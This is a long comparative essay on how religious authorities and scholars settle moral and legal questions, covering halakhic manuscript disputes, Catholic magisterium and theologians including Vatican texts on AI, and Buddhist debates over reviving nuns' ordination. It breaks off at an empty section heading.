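Bleich (1993) recounts in *The Role of Manuscripts in Halakhic Decision-Making* that Maimonides, in the twelfth century, overruled the geonim, the heads of the Babylonian academies, after checking Talmud manuscripts in Egypt that were some five hundred years old. Whether manuscript evidence should change a rule became a harder question after 1565, when Joseph Karo published the *Shulhan Arukh*. Most observant Jews came to accept this code, with glosses by Moses Isserles for Jews of central and eastern Europe.

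The Hazon Ish gave several reasons for objecting to the use of newly discovered manuscripts against the code. One practical reason was that generations of scholars had studied and corrected the familiar books, whereas nobody knew who had copied a text that had just come out of a library. Bleich supports him with a librarian's calculation that a scribe who copies 100,000 words with 99.5 per cent accuracy still makes 500 mistakes. This is a good reason to be careful, but experts can sometimes resolve such doubts by comparing copies or finding early quotations.

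The Hazon Ish also argued that a newly discovered medieval opinion need not overturn Karo's ruling, even if it might seem to make that ruling a minority view. In his view, Karo was not bound to follow the majority and may have known the opinion and rejected it. Other opinions may also still be missing, so nobody can count the majority.

The Hazon Ish's remaining reason was theological. He believed that providence had watched over the Talmud's text. When a correspondent wanted to correct a passage from the Munich manuscript, a famous medieval copy, he asked whether every leading scholar since the Middle Ages had missed the meaning because of one scribal error, and answered, "I will have none of it." Marc Shapiro (2021), in *Response to Criticism Part 4; Rabbi Zvi Yehuda and the Hazon Ish*, discusses another letter, in which the Hazon Ish holds that everything in the Talmud, including its legends,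 reached the sages through a prophetic power, and that anyone who denies this is a heretic.

The Hazon Ish sent that letter to Zvi Yehuda, a student he loved like a son, who was beginning to ask questions and later left the yeshiva world for the army and university. In 1980 Yehuda published an article on his teacher's view of textual criticism. *Archeology Part 2*, a set of class notes (Manning 2018), reports Yehuda's recollection that the Hazon Ish held even Moses' own Torah scroll, if found, to be invalid where it conflicted with the tradition. The historian Shnayer Leiman disagreed with Yehuda and thought the Hazon Ish would have welcomed a correction that was necessary, persuasive and supported by parallel texts. Bleich answers that Leiman left out the end of the Munich letter, where the Hazon Ish suggests that the manuscript may be one that scholars of its time had rejected by majority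 or knew to be faulty.

Even so, the Hazon Ish made exceptions. He once followed the sixteenth-century rabbi Solomon Luria against later authorities because they did not have Luria's book. He also accepted one responsum as the work of a gaon because the attribution seemed obvious to him.

Other decisors went further. Jewish law requires a couple to separate for some days after a virgin bride's first intercourse, but the *Shulhan Arukh* lets the husband lie on her bed when she is not in it. This leniency came from the twelfth-century scholar Rabad, who was explaining a remark by Hai Gaon. An edition of the geonim's responsa published in Leipzig in 1858 convinced Jacob Ettlinger, a German decisor, that Rabad had misunderstood Hai, so Ettlinger forbade what the code allowed.

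Ovadia Yosef, a Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel, later pointed out that Rabad had also said reason supported the leniency. Yosef argued that even if Rabad had misread Hai, the ruling was Rabad's own and later authorities had adopted it, so the rule might still stand if a historian discovered the misreading.

Ettlinger was making the law stricter, which rabbis usually find easier to justify. The Lithuanian scholar Shimon Shkop corrected a rule about how brothers share an inheritance, where a stricter result for one is a loss for another. Isserles had relied on a summary of a medieval author, but the author's own book, once printed, differed from the summary. Shkop wrote that he was afraid to contradict Isserles, but that in such a clear case it was a duty to call the ruling incorrect.

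In the early nineteenth century, rabbis disagreed over whether towns could rely on an *eruv*, a symbolic boundary that permits carrying things on the Sabbath where only rabbinic law forbids it. An eruv cannot permit carrying in a public domain, where biblical law forbids it. Isserles held that a street is a public domain only if 600,000 people use it daily, so no town of his time had one. Jacob of Karlin collected newly available medieval opinions against this condition, argued that Isserles would have changed his mind had he seen them, and prohibited relying on an eruv even in smaller towns. Ephraim Zalman Margolioth answered that nobody could know what most medieval authorities had thought, and that Jews had accepted the code as binding.

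The disagreement is about what gives a ruling its authority. Ettlinger and Shkop assumed that a decisor who claims to follow an earlier text has authority only if he understood it. Margolioth held that the community's acceptance makes the code binding, much as a statute remains law even if its drafters made a mistake. The Hazon Ish thought God would hardly have let everyone be wrong for so long. Isserles himself had written that if a gaon's responsum turns up, judges need not follow later authorities who had not known it. In the eighteenth century Jonathan Eibeschutz nevertheless held that new discoveries could not overturn rulings in the code, because he thought a divine spirit had guided Karo and Isserles. A scholar of manuscripts can say with detachment what follows from each view, but has no academic method for choosing between them.

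Who wrote a passage is a question of fact, and a manuscript specialist is better placed to answer it than a decisor who needs a particular result. Feinstein held that non-Jews receive no heavenly reward for keeping commandments that do not oblige them. When a correspondent cited the medieval commentator Meiri and a sixteenth-century authority against him, Feinstein replied that their view was wrong, so some incompetent student must have written the passages. Bleich calls this explanation "tenuous at best" and notes that a responsum of Maimonides and several other sources also contradict Feinstein.

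Many great Talmudists have taken little interest in such questions. Elisha Friedman (2026), in *R. Hayyim Soloveitchik’s Attitude Towards Girsaot*, describes Soloveitchik, who founded the most influential modern method of Talmud study, as almost indifferent to whether his text was accurate. By contrast, Yechiel Weinberg, one of Hoffmann's successors in Berlin, considered it obligatory to examine manuscripts.

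### Women and the reading of the Torah

On Sabbath mornings a synagogue calls at least seven people to the Torah scroll. The Talmud counts women among those eligible, but adds that the sages said a woman should not read "because of the dignity of the congregation".

In 2001 Mendel Shapiro, a rabbi and lawyer in Jerusalem, argued that Orthodox congregations could call women to the Torah. He thought the congregation's dignity, the sages' reason for excluding women, depended on social attitudes, which had changed, and that a congregation could waive it. He also cited Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century authority who had allowed women to read in a town where all the men were of priestly descent. Daniel Sperber, a rabbi and professor of Talmud at Bar-Ilan University, then compared other uses of the sages' wording and concluded that they were giving advice, not a fixed prohibition. He added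 that where exclusion hurts women, human dignity, which can override rabbinic rules, should outweigh the congregation's dignity.

Yehuda Henkin, a decisor in Jerusalem known for taking women's learning seriously, answered Shapiro in the same issue of the *Edah Journal*. He did not rule out a woman occasionally reading from the Torah in a private home. But he argued that, whatever the theoretical case, calling women to the Torah in synagogue was outside the Orthodox consensus, and that a congregation that did so would not stay Orthodox for long.

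The brothers Aryeh and Dov Frimer, a chemist and a lawyer who are both rabbis, published a long reply in 2013. They collected passages in which the wording that Sperber read as advice introduces a binding rule. They also argued that human dignity can suspend a rabbinic rule in an emergency but cannot abolish a rule just because people find it insulting. Otherwise, any rabbinic law would lapse as soon as enough people resented it.

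A historian can test what the sages' phrase meant and whether Meir's ruling is authentic. The Frimers' objection about human dignity concerns how the legal system works, so historical research alone will not answer it. Henkin's argument depends even less on the old texts, because he treats present consensus as evidence of what Orthodox law permits. That consensus can change, and respected decisors help change it. Since 2002 some congregations that regard themselves as Orthodox, such as Shira Hadasha in Jerusalem, have called women to the Torah, but most Orthodox synagogues still do not.

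### Louis Jacobs and the Conservative law committee

In *We Have Reason to Believe* (1957), Louis Jacobs, a British Orthodox rabbi with a doctorate, accepted what Hoffmann had rejected, that human beings had composed the Pentateuch over a long period. He argued that Jews should keep its commandments all the same. His Talmudic learning was not in doubt, but in 1961 Chief Rabbi Israel Brodie blocked his appointment as principal of Jews' College, which trained Orthodox ministers. In 1964 Brodie refused to let him return to his old pulpit, and many of his congregants left and founded a synagogue for him. Brodie's decisions determined who would teach the next generation of Orthodox ministers, though they could not show that Jacobs was wrong about the Bible.

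The Conservative movement, which counts Frankel as a forerunner, trains its rabbis in both law and critical scholarship. Its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards has 25 voting members, all rabbis, and six votes are enough to approve an opinion. The committee can therefore approve two opinions that contradict each other, and each congregation's rabbi chooses between them.

In 1990 it did this for dying patients. Elliot Dorff compared the terminally ill to people with a fatal physical defect, whose lives the old law protected less strictly, and allowed doctors to withdraw artificial feeding. Avram Reisner reasoned from the legal category of a person on the point of death and did not allow it. In his Rabbinical Assembly responsum, Dorff called their disagreement a dispute in the name of Heaven. He introduced his own method by citing a new article by Louis Newman, a professor of religion in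 Minnesota.

### Woodchoppers and respirators

Newman's article "Woodchoppers and Respirators" (1990) is about a passage in the *Shulhan Arukh* on the *goses*, a person whose death is imminent. Nobody may hasten that death, but Isserles permits removing something that merely prevents it, such as the noise of a woodchopper outside or salt on the patient's tongue. Many writers on Jewish medical ethics treated this as a precedent for switching off a respirator.

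Washofsky's *The Woodchopper Revisited* sets out Newman's two objections to using the passage. First, a goses will probably die within 72 hours, whereas a terminally ill patient may live for months. Second, it is not obvious that a respirator resembles a woodchopper, since no one considered chopping wood a medical treatment. Newman concluded that the text gives no answer until a reader decides which similarities matter. He wanted ethicists to stop writing "Judaism teaches" and to say instead what they find in the sources, given their own assumptions.

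Newman repeated the argument for fertility treatment two years later in *The Challenges of New Reproductive Technologies for Jewish Ethics*. He recalls that some writers used the story of Abraham, who fathered a child by Sarah's servant Hagar, as a precedent for surrogacy. Others replied that Hagar lived in Abraham's household and was not paid. Newman argues that interpreters are still not free to say anything they like, and he borrows Dworkin's comparison of judges to novelists who take turns writing one book. Each can take the plot somewhere new but has to make it fit the earlier chapters.

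Mark Washofsky, a Reform scholar of Jewish law, complains that Newman hardly looked at decisors. He examined five Orthodox writers and a 1994 responsum of the CCAR, the Reform rabbis' association. All of them knew that a respirator is not a woodchopper, and each gave a reason for accepting or rejecting the comparison:

| Writer | Reason |
|---|---|
| Jakobovits | The Torah is not indifferent to the pleas of people who suffer |
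| Rabinovitz | The woodchopper and the respirator both prolong life artificially |
| Levy | His own medical knowledge counts against the comparison |
| Waldenberg | God does not want doctors to extend a life that has lost all independent vitality |
| Feinstein | People may remove the impediment only because the patient is in great pain |
| CCAR | The woodchopper and the salt can stand for futile treatment |

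The unconscious man on the ventilator is probably not in pain, so Feinstein's reason for switching off the machine probably does not apply to him. Waldenberg's reason does apply if the man's brain can no longer make him breathe. A hospital that knew only that both rabbis cited the woodchopper might expect them to agree. Because the rabbis read the code differently, anyone who adopts it as an answer key for students or an AI system still has to choose whose reading to use.

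Newman also wanted ethicists to defend their assumptions against the alternatives, and Washofsky admits that decisors often don't. He compares them to judges, who write as if there were one correct answer, while a scholar writing in a law review can explore several. The comparison explains why responsa sound so certain, but it also means that one responsum is a poor guide to how open a question is. Washofsky largely agrees with Newman's larger point that no analogy proves itself, but replies that rabbis who gave up analogies could not apply old texts to new machines.

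Decisors have also found solutions that neither the woodchopper case nor a survey of opinions would suggest. Waldenberg proposed fitting respirators with timers. When the timer stopped the machine, doctors could examine the patient and decide whether to restart it. If they didn't, they would be withholding treatment instead of interrupting it. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 uses the same idea. People who see no moral difference between stopping a machine and not restarting it may find this artificial, but it may determine whether a family whose rabbi does see a difference can let a relative die.

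### How books displaced custom

The people in all these disputes assume that Jews look for the law in texts. Haym Soloveitchik, a historian of Jewish law and a great-grandson of Hayyim Soloveitchik, argued that they used to do so much less. *Rupture and Reconstruction* (Soloveitchik, 1994) identifies the great change in the religious life of his generation as "the new and controlling role that texts now play". In eastern Europe, children had learned how to keep the law by watching their parents and neighbours, a tradition he called "mimetic". Secularisation and migration weakened this tradition, and the Holocaust destroyed most of the communities that had sustained it. People who no longer trusted what they had seen at home turned to books, and to the yeshiva heads who had mastered them. This helps explain why stricter practice spread, and why *da'at Torah* appealed to people who had lost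 older guides.

One of Soloveitchik's examples is the minimum amount of food or drink that a commandment requires, such as the matzah people must eat at Passover. Families had eaten the amount their parents ate. Soloveitchik observed that by the 1990s exact measures had become common among Modern Orthodox Jews, and that younger people in that community took them for granted.

Hillel Goldberg, in *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, challenged this account's evidence and methods. Benjamin Brown, a biographer of the Hazon Ish, finds that learned rabbis distrusted popular practice before modernisation began. The loss of eastern European communities therefore cannot be the whole cause, though it may explain why ordinary families began to share the rabbis' distrust. Woolf, in *The Canopy's Dissolution*, notes that Soloveitchik's essay leaves out Jews from the Middle East and North Africa,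 who had a similar tradition of learning by imitation. Soloveitchik has insisted, according to The Jewish Press (2022), that readers seriously misunderstood parts of the essay.

The Hazon Ish, who trusted the books scholars had handed down more than any new manuscript, also favoured measures larger than many families had used. If a woman asks whether her grandmother's small wine cup is big enough for the Sabbath blessing, a historian can tell her that pious Jews used such cups for generations. Yechiel Michel Epstein, a decisor who often defended common practice, might have taken that as evidence that the cup was valid, but a follower of the Hazon Ish would measure it against the larger standard.

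## Catholic theologians between bishops and universities

Unlike Judaism and Sunni Islam, the Catholic Church has a single teaching office, the magisterium, that can settle a moral question for all its members. The pope and the bishops hold this office, but many of the people who know Catholic moral teaching best are university theologians. The Church has never fully settled how far bishops may correct them.

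Thomas Aquinas, who taught theology in Paris in the thirteenth century, distinguished the *magisterium* of the pastoral chair, held by bishops, from that of the teaching chair, held by professors, as the National Catholic Reporter's *Putting the church's shifts in spheres of authority in historical perspective* explains. In *When Magisterium Intervenes* (2014), the American theologian Richard Gaillardetz describes the theology faculties of universities such as Paris and Bologna as the main arbiters of medieval disputes. In the 1330s, for example, Pope John XXII preached that the souls of the saints would not fully see God until the Last Judgment. The Paris masters rejected this, John withdrew it on his deathbed, and his successor defined the opposite view as doctrine.

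The meaning of "magisterium" narrowed in the nineteenth century. In 1863 Pius IX heard that theologians meeting in Munich thought Catholic scholars had to accept only what the Church had solemnly declared. Martens (2026), in *What is the 'ordinary magisterium'?*, traces the term "ordinary magisterium" to the pope's reply, which extended the obligation to what bishops throughout the world teach in common as revealed. "The magisterium" now usually means the pope and bishops, though Phan (2023), in *From Magisterium to Magisteria*, notes that some recent theologians use the plural, "magisteria".

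Avery Dulles, an American Jesuit, defended the older usage in his 1980 paper *The Two Magisteria*. In his view, the Church needs official teachers to establish its doctrine and theologians to investigate questions of faith as scholars. He thought that no one outside the Church, however learned, could belong to its theological magisterium. Al-Ghazālī similarly required a mufti to be a Muslim.

### What Catholics have to accept

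The Second Vatican Council's constitution *Lumen Gentium* (1964) requires Catholics to give a "religious submission" of mind and will even to papal teaching that is not infallible. *Donum Veritatis* (1990) sets out what different kinds of Church teaching require of Catholics. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, issued it under Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI.

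| Kind of teaching | Response |
|---|---|
| Truth that God has revealed, taught infallibly | Belief, as an act of faith |
| Truth closely connected with revelation, taught definitively | Firm acceptance |
| Teaching not meant as definitive | Religious submission of will and intellect |
| Judgment that depends partly on changeable circumstances or conjecture | Readiness to submit, though a theologian may question its timing, form or even content |

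Submission of will and intellect means more than keeping quiet. Catholics should try to understand the teaching and make it their own.

Popes and bishops seldom state how authoritative a teaching is. Under *Lumen Gentium*, readers must judge the weight of a papal teaching from the type of document, how often the pope repeats it and how he words it. This takes historical knowledge, so bishops depend on theologians even to establish how much authority earlier bishops exercised. The judgment is especially hard when a teaching is said to be infallible because bishops around the world have agreed on it, since there may be no single document to consult. Under canon law, no doctrine counts as infallibly defined unless that status is clearly evident.

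### Four grades at one bedside

Suppose the unconscious man on the ventilator is a Catholic. The Church teaches that it is gravely wrong to kill an innocent person directly. In a 1998 commentary, Ratzinger and his deputy gave this as an example of revealed truth, the highest grade of Church teaching.

The Vatican's 1998 doctrinal commentary on the Profession of Faith puts the wrongness of euthanasia, which John Paul II had confirmed in his encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), in the second grade of Church teaching, which Catholics must hold definitively. But Joseph Ratzinger later explained that the commentary was an aid to understanding and had no binding force of its own, so this classification is open to argument.

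John Paul II distinguished euthanasia from giving up treatment that is out of proportion to any expected benefit, so switching off a ventilator need not be euthanasia. In 1957 Pius XII had told a group of anaesthetists that they could stop artificial respiration in hopeless cases because it went beyond ordinary treatment.

The teaching on feeding tubes is an example of the third grade of teaching. In 2007, in reply to a question from the American bishops, the Congregation said that patients in a vegetative state should in principle receive food and water, by tube if necessary, for as long as this nourishes them. Benedict XVI approved the reply. A theologian who doubts it is not a heretic but still has a duty to do more than consider it respectfully.

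Whether a ventilator has become an excessive burden for a particular patient is a judgment his family and doctors have to make, based on his condition and what he would have wanted. No pope has ruled on his case. Someone who told them only that the Church forbids euthanasia would state a definitive teaching correctly but might still mislead them about whether they may turn the ventilator off.

### From Land O'Lakes to the mandatum

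In the spring of 1967 the Catholic University of America in Washington, which the American bishops had founded, tried to drop Charles Curran, a young priest who taught moral theology. Students and professors went on strike, and the trustees gave way within about a week. That July Theodore Hesburgh, president of the University of Notre Dame, gathered a group of Catholic educators at Land O'Lakes, Wisconsin. They declared that a Catholic university must have "true autonomy and academic freedom" from every outside authority, including the clergy.

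A year later Paul VI upheld the Church's ban on artificial contraception in *Humanae Vitae*, against the advice of most of the commission he had consulted. The official who presented the encyclical to the press said that it was not infallible. The next day Curran and his colleagues released a statement arguing that theologians had a duty to evaluate noninfallible teaching, and that couples could responsibly decide that contraception was permissible in some circumstances. More than 600 scholars eventually signed it.

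In 1978 John Ford and Germain Grisez argued that bishops had taught the ban on contraception so consistently, for so long, that it was already infallible. Francis Sullivan, a Jesuit who taught in Rome, replied that the bishops would also have had to agree that Catholics must hold the teaching definitively, and he did not think anyone had shown this.

Hans Küng, a Swiss priest at the University of Tübingen in Germany, questioned infallibility altogether in a 1970 book. In December 1979 the Congregation declared that he "can no longer be considered a Catholic theologian", and the local bishop withdrew his canonical mission, the Church's licence to teach. Tübingen is a state university, but German agreements with the Church require its Catholic theology professors to hold this licence. The university therefore moved Küng's institute for ecumenical research out of the Catholic faculty. He kept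 his professorship and lectured until he retired in 1996, but no longer as a teacher of future priests. Dulles traced such licences for professors to Germany after 1848, when the Church wanted to protect Catholic teachers from state interference.

Meanwhile the Congregation was investigating Curran, who by then disagreed with official teaching on issues including sterilisation, homosexual acts and divorce. He replied that none of these teachings was infallible, and offered to stop teaching sexual ethics. In July 1986 Ratzinger wrote that he was neither suitable nor eligible to teach Catholic theology. The university suspended him, and he sued it for breach of contract.

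In February 1989 Judge Frederick Weisberg ruled for the university. He accepted that it had perhaps wanted both to promise academic freedom and to remain loyal to Rome. But he held that it could choose between them when they conflicted, and that nothing in Curran's contract guaranteed it would choose academic freedom. He did not need to decide whether Curran was right about divorce, or even a good theologian. The American Association of University Professors censured the university the following year. Curran, like Küng, remained a priest, and later took a chair at Southern Methodist University in Dallas.

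In August 1990 John Paul II issued *Ex Corde Ecclesiae*, a set of rules for Catholic universities. It repeated a requirement from the 1983 code of canon law that teachers of theology have a *mandatum*, or mandate, from the competent church authority, usually the local bishop. American bishops and universities argued for a decade about how to implement this requirement. Under the rules that took effect in 2001, the professor promises to teach authentic Catholic doctrine and not to present anything contrary to it as Catholic. Some theologians refused to request a mandatum. Many dioceses and colleges do not publish who has one, so a student may be unable to find out whether a professor does.

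### Whether theologians teach in the Church's name

Defenders of academic freedom argue that theology needs it in order to be truthful. If professors can lose their posts for concluding that a teaching is mistaken, their agreement with the teaching is poor evidence that it is right. Dulles, who was no radical, wanted theologians to keep some autonomy and critical distance. He also feared that requiring every theologian to have a canonical mission would draw bishops into scholarly quarrels. *Donum Veritatis, the Roman Instruction on the Ecclesial Vocation of the Theologian?*, on a site that campaigns for women priests, argues more bluntly that the papacy has long been determined to control theology.

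The history of church teaching on religious freedom supports their case. In 1955 the superiors of John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, stopped him from publishing on the subject. Ten years later he helped to draft the Second Vatican Council's declaration in favour of religious freedom. In press remarks reprinted as *Cardinal Ratzinger* (1990), Ratzinger himself cited nineteenth-century papal statements on religious freedom as an example of teaching whose details later needed correction.

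In *Donum Veritatis*, the Congregation grants that some documents on practical questions have had deficiencies, but denies that this justifies public dissent. A theologian who cannot accept a noninfallible teaching should study it further, take the problem to the authorities and avoid the mass media. If nothing changes, the theologian may have to suffer in silence, trusting that the truth will prevail. Murray more or less followed this course, and his view did prevail. But the council could use his ideas because he had published so much before he was ordered to stop.

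The Congregation's main argument is that theologians study a revelation they have received through the Church, and that if they discard this starting point they are no longer doing theology. Those who accept a canonical mission also agree to teach in the Church's name, and Catholics have a right to hear the Church's message from them without distortion. If 600 theologians could overrule a pope, they would form an unappointed teaching authority, which the Congregation calls a "parallel magisterium".

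The Congregation also holds that a magisterial teaching can be valid even if the argument for it is weak, because God assists the teachers. This is consistent for someone who believes in that assistance. It means that Curran could have refuted every argument in *Humanae Vitae* without showing that the teaching was false.

The argument that theologians teach in the Church's name is strong for professors who have accepted its commission, but it doesn't cover everyone. Under the American bishops' own rules, holders of a mandatum teach in their own name, by virtue of their baptism and academic competence. A bishop can still fairly insist that they not present their opinions as the Church's, and any honest scholar should accept that. But this is a reason to relabel a course rather than remove its teacher, and Tübingen's arrangement for Küng did roughly that.

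### The complaint from religious studies

Many secular scholars of religion think theologians under these rules are not free enough to count as independent experts. Donald Wiebe, a Canadian philosopher of religion, argued in a 1984 article that the academic study of religion had lost its nerve by letting theology back in after claiming to separate from it. The Congregation almost concedes his point about method, since it treats revelation as a fixed principle of theology. Thomas A. Lewis, by contrast, would leave every authority open to question.

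Still, the restriction affects some subjects much more than others. John Meier, a priest who taught at Catholic University during and after the Curran case, concluded in 1991 that, on historical evidence alone, the "brothers" of Jesus were most probably his siblings, although the Church teaches that Mary remained a virgin all her life. Meier kept his post and later moved to Notre Dame. He had carefully separated what a historian can establish from what Catholics believe. This was harder for Curran because he wrote about what Catholics may do.

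An outsider can therefore trust a licensed theologian to report what the Church teaches on contraception, but professors with no licence to lose are a better source on how convincing Catholic scholars find the teaching.

### Three texts on artificial intelligence

Within three years, academic theologians, Vatican officials and a pope all published on artificial intelligence, and the academics came first. In December 2023 a research group attached to the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture released *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, by about twenty theologians, philosophers and ethicists, mostly at North American universities. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, described it as a guide to discussion for Catholics and non-Catholics. A Vatican office brought the group together, but nobody has to assent to the book, and readers can judge it like any other academic work.

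The heads of the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education signed its 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, as did Paul Tighe, the bishop who founded the Centre for Digital Culture. Francis approved the note and ordered its publication. Under *Donum Veritatis*, documents of the doctrinal office that a pope expressly approves share in his ordinary magisterium. In a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, Filipović, who teaches social ethics in Vienna, sees the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI. *AI and the Vatican* points out that the note differs from most of the doctrinal office's recent notes, which were meant to correct errors or reaffirm disputed teachings.

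Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and capital that began modern Catholic social teaching. According to the Wikipedia article *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he presented it in person, which popes usually leave to cardinals, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended.

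As a pope's own teaching, *Magnifica Humanitas* has more authority than the note or the academics' book. But not every sentence in it requires the same response from Catholics. Dulles observed that most of what popes write in encyclicals is explanation, which they do not normally put forward as propositions requiring assent. The statement that every person has dignity restates settled doctrine, but a pope's prediction about how a technology will affect employment could be wrong.

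Academics can also defend possibilities that no Vatican office is likely to endorse. Brian Cutter, a philosopher at Notre Dame who contributed to the 2023 volume, has argued separately in "The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis" that some future AI systems might have immaterial souls. He assumes that human beings have them. If we met aliens who reasoned and talked as we do, we would probably conclude that they had souls too, even if their bodies were made of something different. Cutter sees no good reason to treat a machine with general intelligence differently, provided that it is physically suited to work with a soul. He recommends a middling degree of confidence in the hypothesis.

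In *Antiqua et Nova*, the two offices call AI "a tool, not a person" and deny that any AI application can genuinely feel empathy. A footnote refers readers to the academics' volume for further discussion of human intelligence. In another footnote, the offices reject in advance something close to Cutter's conclusion, writing that even if a future artificial general intelligence seemed truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature".

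These statements do not all carry the same authority. The offices also teach that people keep their dignity when they cannot use their abilities, as when they are unconscious. Popes have taught this many times, and it rests on the belief that God made human beings in his image. The claim about general intelligence appears in a footnote and is partly philosophy and partly a forecast about machines that did not yet exist. It carries much less authority by *Lumen Gentium*'s tests, which are the kind of document, how often the teaching is repeated and how it is worded.

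A Catholic theologian persuaded by Cutter could therefore question the footnote, but under the 1990 rules only as a hypothesis and preferably not in the mass media. Cutter needs no mandatum, because the requirement covers theology and he teaches philosophy. Someone who wants the Church's position on whether machines can be persons should quote the note and state how much authority it has. Cutter's article is evidence that a Catholic philosopher can accept the human soul and still think the question open.

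## Monastics, meditation teachers and scholars on Buddhist ethics

No Buddhist office can settle a moral question for all Buddhists the way the magisterium can for Catholics. Buddhism's oldest institution is the sangha, the community of monks and nuns, and its rules apply only to its members. The family of an unconscious Buddhist man on a ventilator can ask a monk for advice but need not take it.

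The monk, however, is bound by the Vinaya, the monastic code, which expels a monk who intentionally kills a human being or encourages someone to die. In one of its cases, monks were expelled for praising death to a sick man out of compassion. A monk may therefore not tell the family everything he thinks, and a hospital should not mistake his caution for the Buddhist view of ventilators.

### Where monks, lay teachers and scholars get their standing

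A quorum of fully ordained monks has to admit each new monk, and monks trace this line of ordinations back to the Buddha. Seniority depends on the date of ordination, so a monk with a doctorate bows to a less educated one who ordained a year earlier. Three versions of the Vinaya, the monastic code, are still in use: the Theravada version in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia, the Dharmaguptaka in East Asia, and the Mulasarvastivada among Tibetans. No council has authority over all three. Lay Buddhists usually undertake five precepts, against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxicants. The sangha's only formal penalty against lay people is to refuse alms from those who have wronged it.

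Many Western Buddhists learn from lay teachers rather than monastics. A Zen master may authorise a student to teach, while Insight Meditation centres, which grew out of Burmese and Thai practice, run their own training programmes. Someone who teaches mindfulness in a hospital may have only a course certificate. A teacher's authorisation is some evidence that they can guide meditation, and a doctorate in Buddhist studies is usually evidence that its holder can read Pali or Sanskrit, but neither is much evidence of the other skill. Some people have both qualifications, and several of them have taken part in the long dispute over nuns.

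### Who can ordain a nun

Both monks and existing bhikkhunis, or fully ordained nuns, are usually needed to ordain a new bhikkhuni. Sri Lanka's order of nuns died out in the eleventh century, and the abbot who brought monastic ordination to Tibet in the eighth century had no nuns with him. But Sri Lankan nuns had carried their ordination to China in the early fifth century. That line survives, although the Chinese nuns later adopted the Dharmaguptaka code.

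In July 2007 the University of Hamburg held a congress on reviving full ordination for women. According to The Berzin Archives' *Bhikshuni vinaya and ordination lineages* (2007), 65 speakers addressed nearly 400 people from 19 countries. Bhikkhu Bodhi, an American Theravada monk and translator, outlined two ways for Tibetan monks to proceed. They could recognize as nuns of their own tradition the Tibetan women who had already taken Dharmaguptaka ordination, or they could ordain women by themselves until there were enough senior nuns to take part. Most of the panel supported one or the other.

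Samdhong Rinpoche, a monk who then headed the Tibetan government in exile, reported the legal objections. According to the Indian commentaries that Tibetans follow, each new method of ordination invalidated the earlier ones, and many Tibetan scholars deny that two traditions can conduct an ordination together. Wu Yin, a nun from Taiwan, said she would accept any decision "so long as it is not the decision to make more research."

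The Dalai Lama (2002), in *Sakyadhita International Conference on Buddhist Women in Taiwan*, had already written that no single person had the authority to decide. In Hamburg he said that the Buddha would undoubtedly give permission if he were alive, but that he was not a Buddha. He needed broad agreement among senior Tibetan monks, some of whom strongly resisted. Unlike Paul VI on contraception, he was supported by most of those he consulted, but he still said he could not act.

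He thought he did have authority over some matters. Buddhist texts describe a flat earth and a moon that gives off its own light, and he said that Tibetans could correct such claims without a meeting of the sangha. Over the objections of some senior monks, he also announced preparations for nuns to take the geshema examination, for the highest degree in his school. The first twenty nuns graduated in 2016, and Tibetan Review's *33 more earn Tibetan Buddhists’ top Gelug school degree for nuns* (2026) reports on the latest group. A Tibetan nun can therefore be as learned as a senior monk while remaining a novice.

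### Two monks read the same three rules

In *The Legality of Bhikkhunī Ordination* (2013), Anālayo argues that the Theravada monastic code already allows monks to restart the order of nuns. He is a German monk with a doctorate and a university affiliation, but he deliberately argues as a jurist, taking the code's account at face value whether or not he believes it is historically accurate.

In that account, the Buddha first ruled that women should seek ordination from both monks and nuns. Mahapajapati, his foster mother and the first nun, then asked what to do about her followers, since she could not form a quorum alone. He told the monks to ordain them. Later, women were ashamed to answer the monks' questions about their genitals and menstruation, so he had the nuns question and ordain candidates first.

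Anālayo notes that the Buddha never withdrew his earlier permission for monks to ordain women, though he explicitly abolished the old procedure when he changed how men are ordained. Anālayo concludes that monks may still ordain women whenever no nuns can do so. In 1998 Chinese nuns and monks ordained a group of Sri Lankan women at Bodhgaya in India, and Theravada monks then ordained them again. On Anālayo's reading, the second ceremony was valid even if the first was not.

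The American monk Ṭhānissaro (2018), in *The Question of Bhikkhunī Ordination*, answers that a later version of a Vinaya rule automatically replaces an earlier one unless the Buddha made clear that he wanted to keep both. For example, the Buddha required ten monks for an ordination, then allowed five in outlying districts and defined those districts. He set no such limit on the later rule about nuns, so Ṭhānissaro thinks the monks' permission has lapsed.

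Both monks argue from the Buddha's silence on whether the old rule still applied. Anālayo reasons that the Buddha would have said so if he were abolishing it, and Ṭhānissaro reasons that he would have said so if he were keeping it. Each can cite cases in which the code is explicit. A philologist can check those cases, but they do not determine what a monk should infer when the code is not explicit.

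Ṭhānissaro also complains that Anālayo, writing as a historian, has argued that the requirement for both communities to take part was probably a later addition. If so, the sequence of events on which Anālayo's legal argument depends never took place. But Theravada monks undertake to follow the code they have, much as Margolioth thought Jews had accepted the *Shulhan Arukh*, so Anālayo can reasonably keep the legal question separate from the historical one.

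Ṭhānissaro's other argument concerns monastic training. A new nun must live with a trained nun for at least two years, and monks may not live with nuns. Once the last trained nun has died, he argues, nobody can pass on that training, and a woman who learns it from books may follow her own preconceptions. Supporters of revival can point to the Chinese line, but Ṭhānissaro replies that its nuns train under different rules. The Australian monk Sujato had said in Hamburg that nobody can be completely sure of any ordination line, including the monks'. His point weakens the demand for a provably unbroken line, but it doesn't address the lack of experienced teachers.

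Scholars settled some questions. They traced the Chinese nuns' line to Sri Lanka, and Anālayo found no record that the Dharmaguptaka and Theravada traditions had ever expelled each other. *Like Stars in the Day*, a 2022 post by Dakini Translations, suggests that such work may matter little to the people who decide on nuns' ordination. The organisers of one conference on the subject sent their research to 200 leading Tibetan monastics and scholars, and only 13 replied despite repeated reminders.

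### Perth, Colombo and Thimphu

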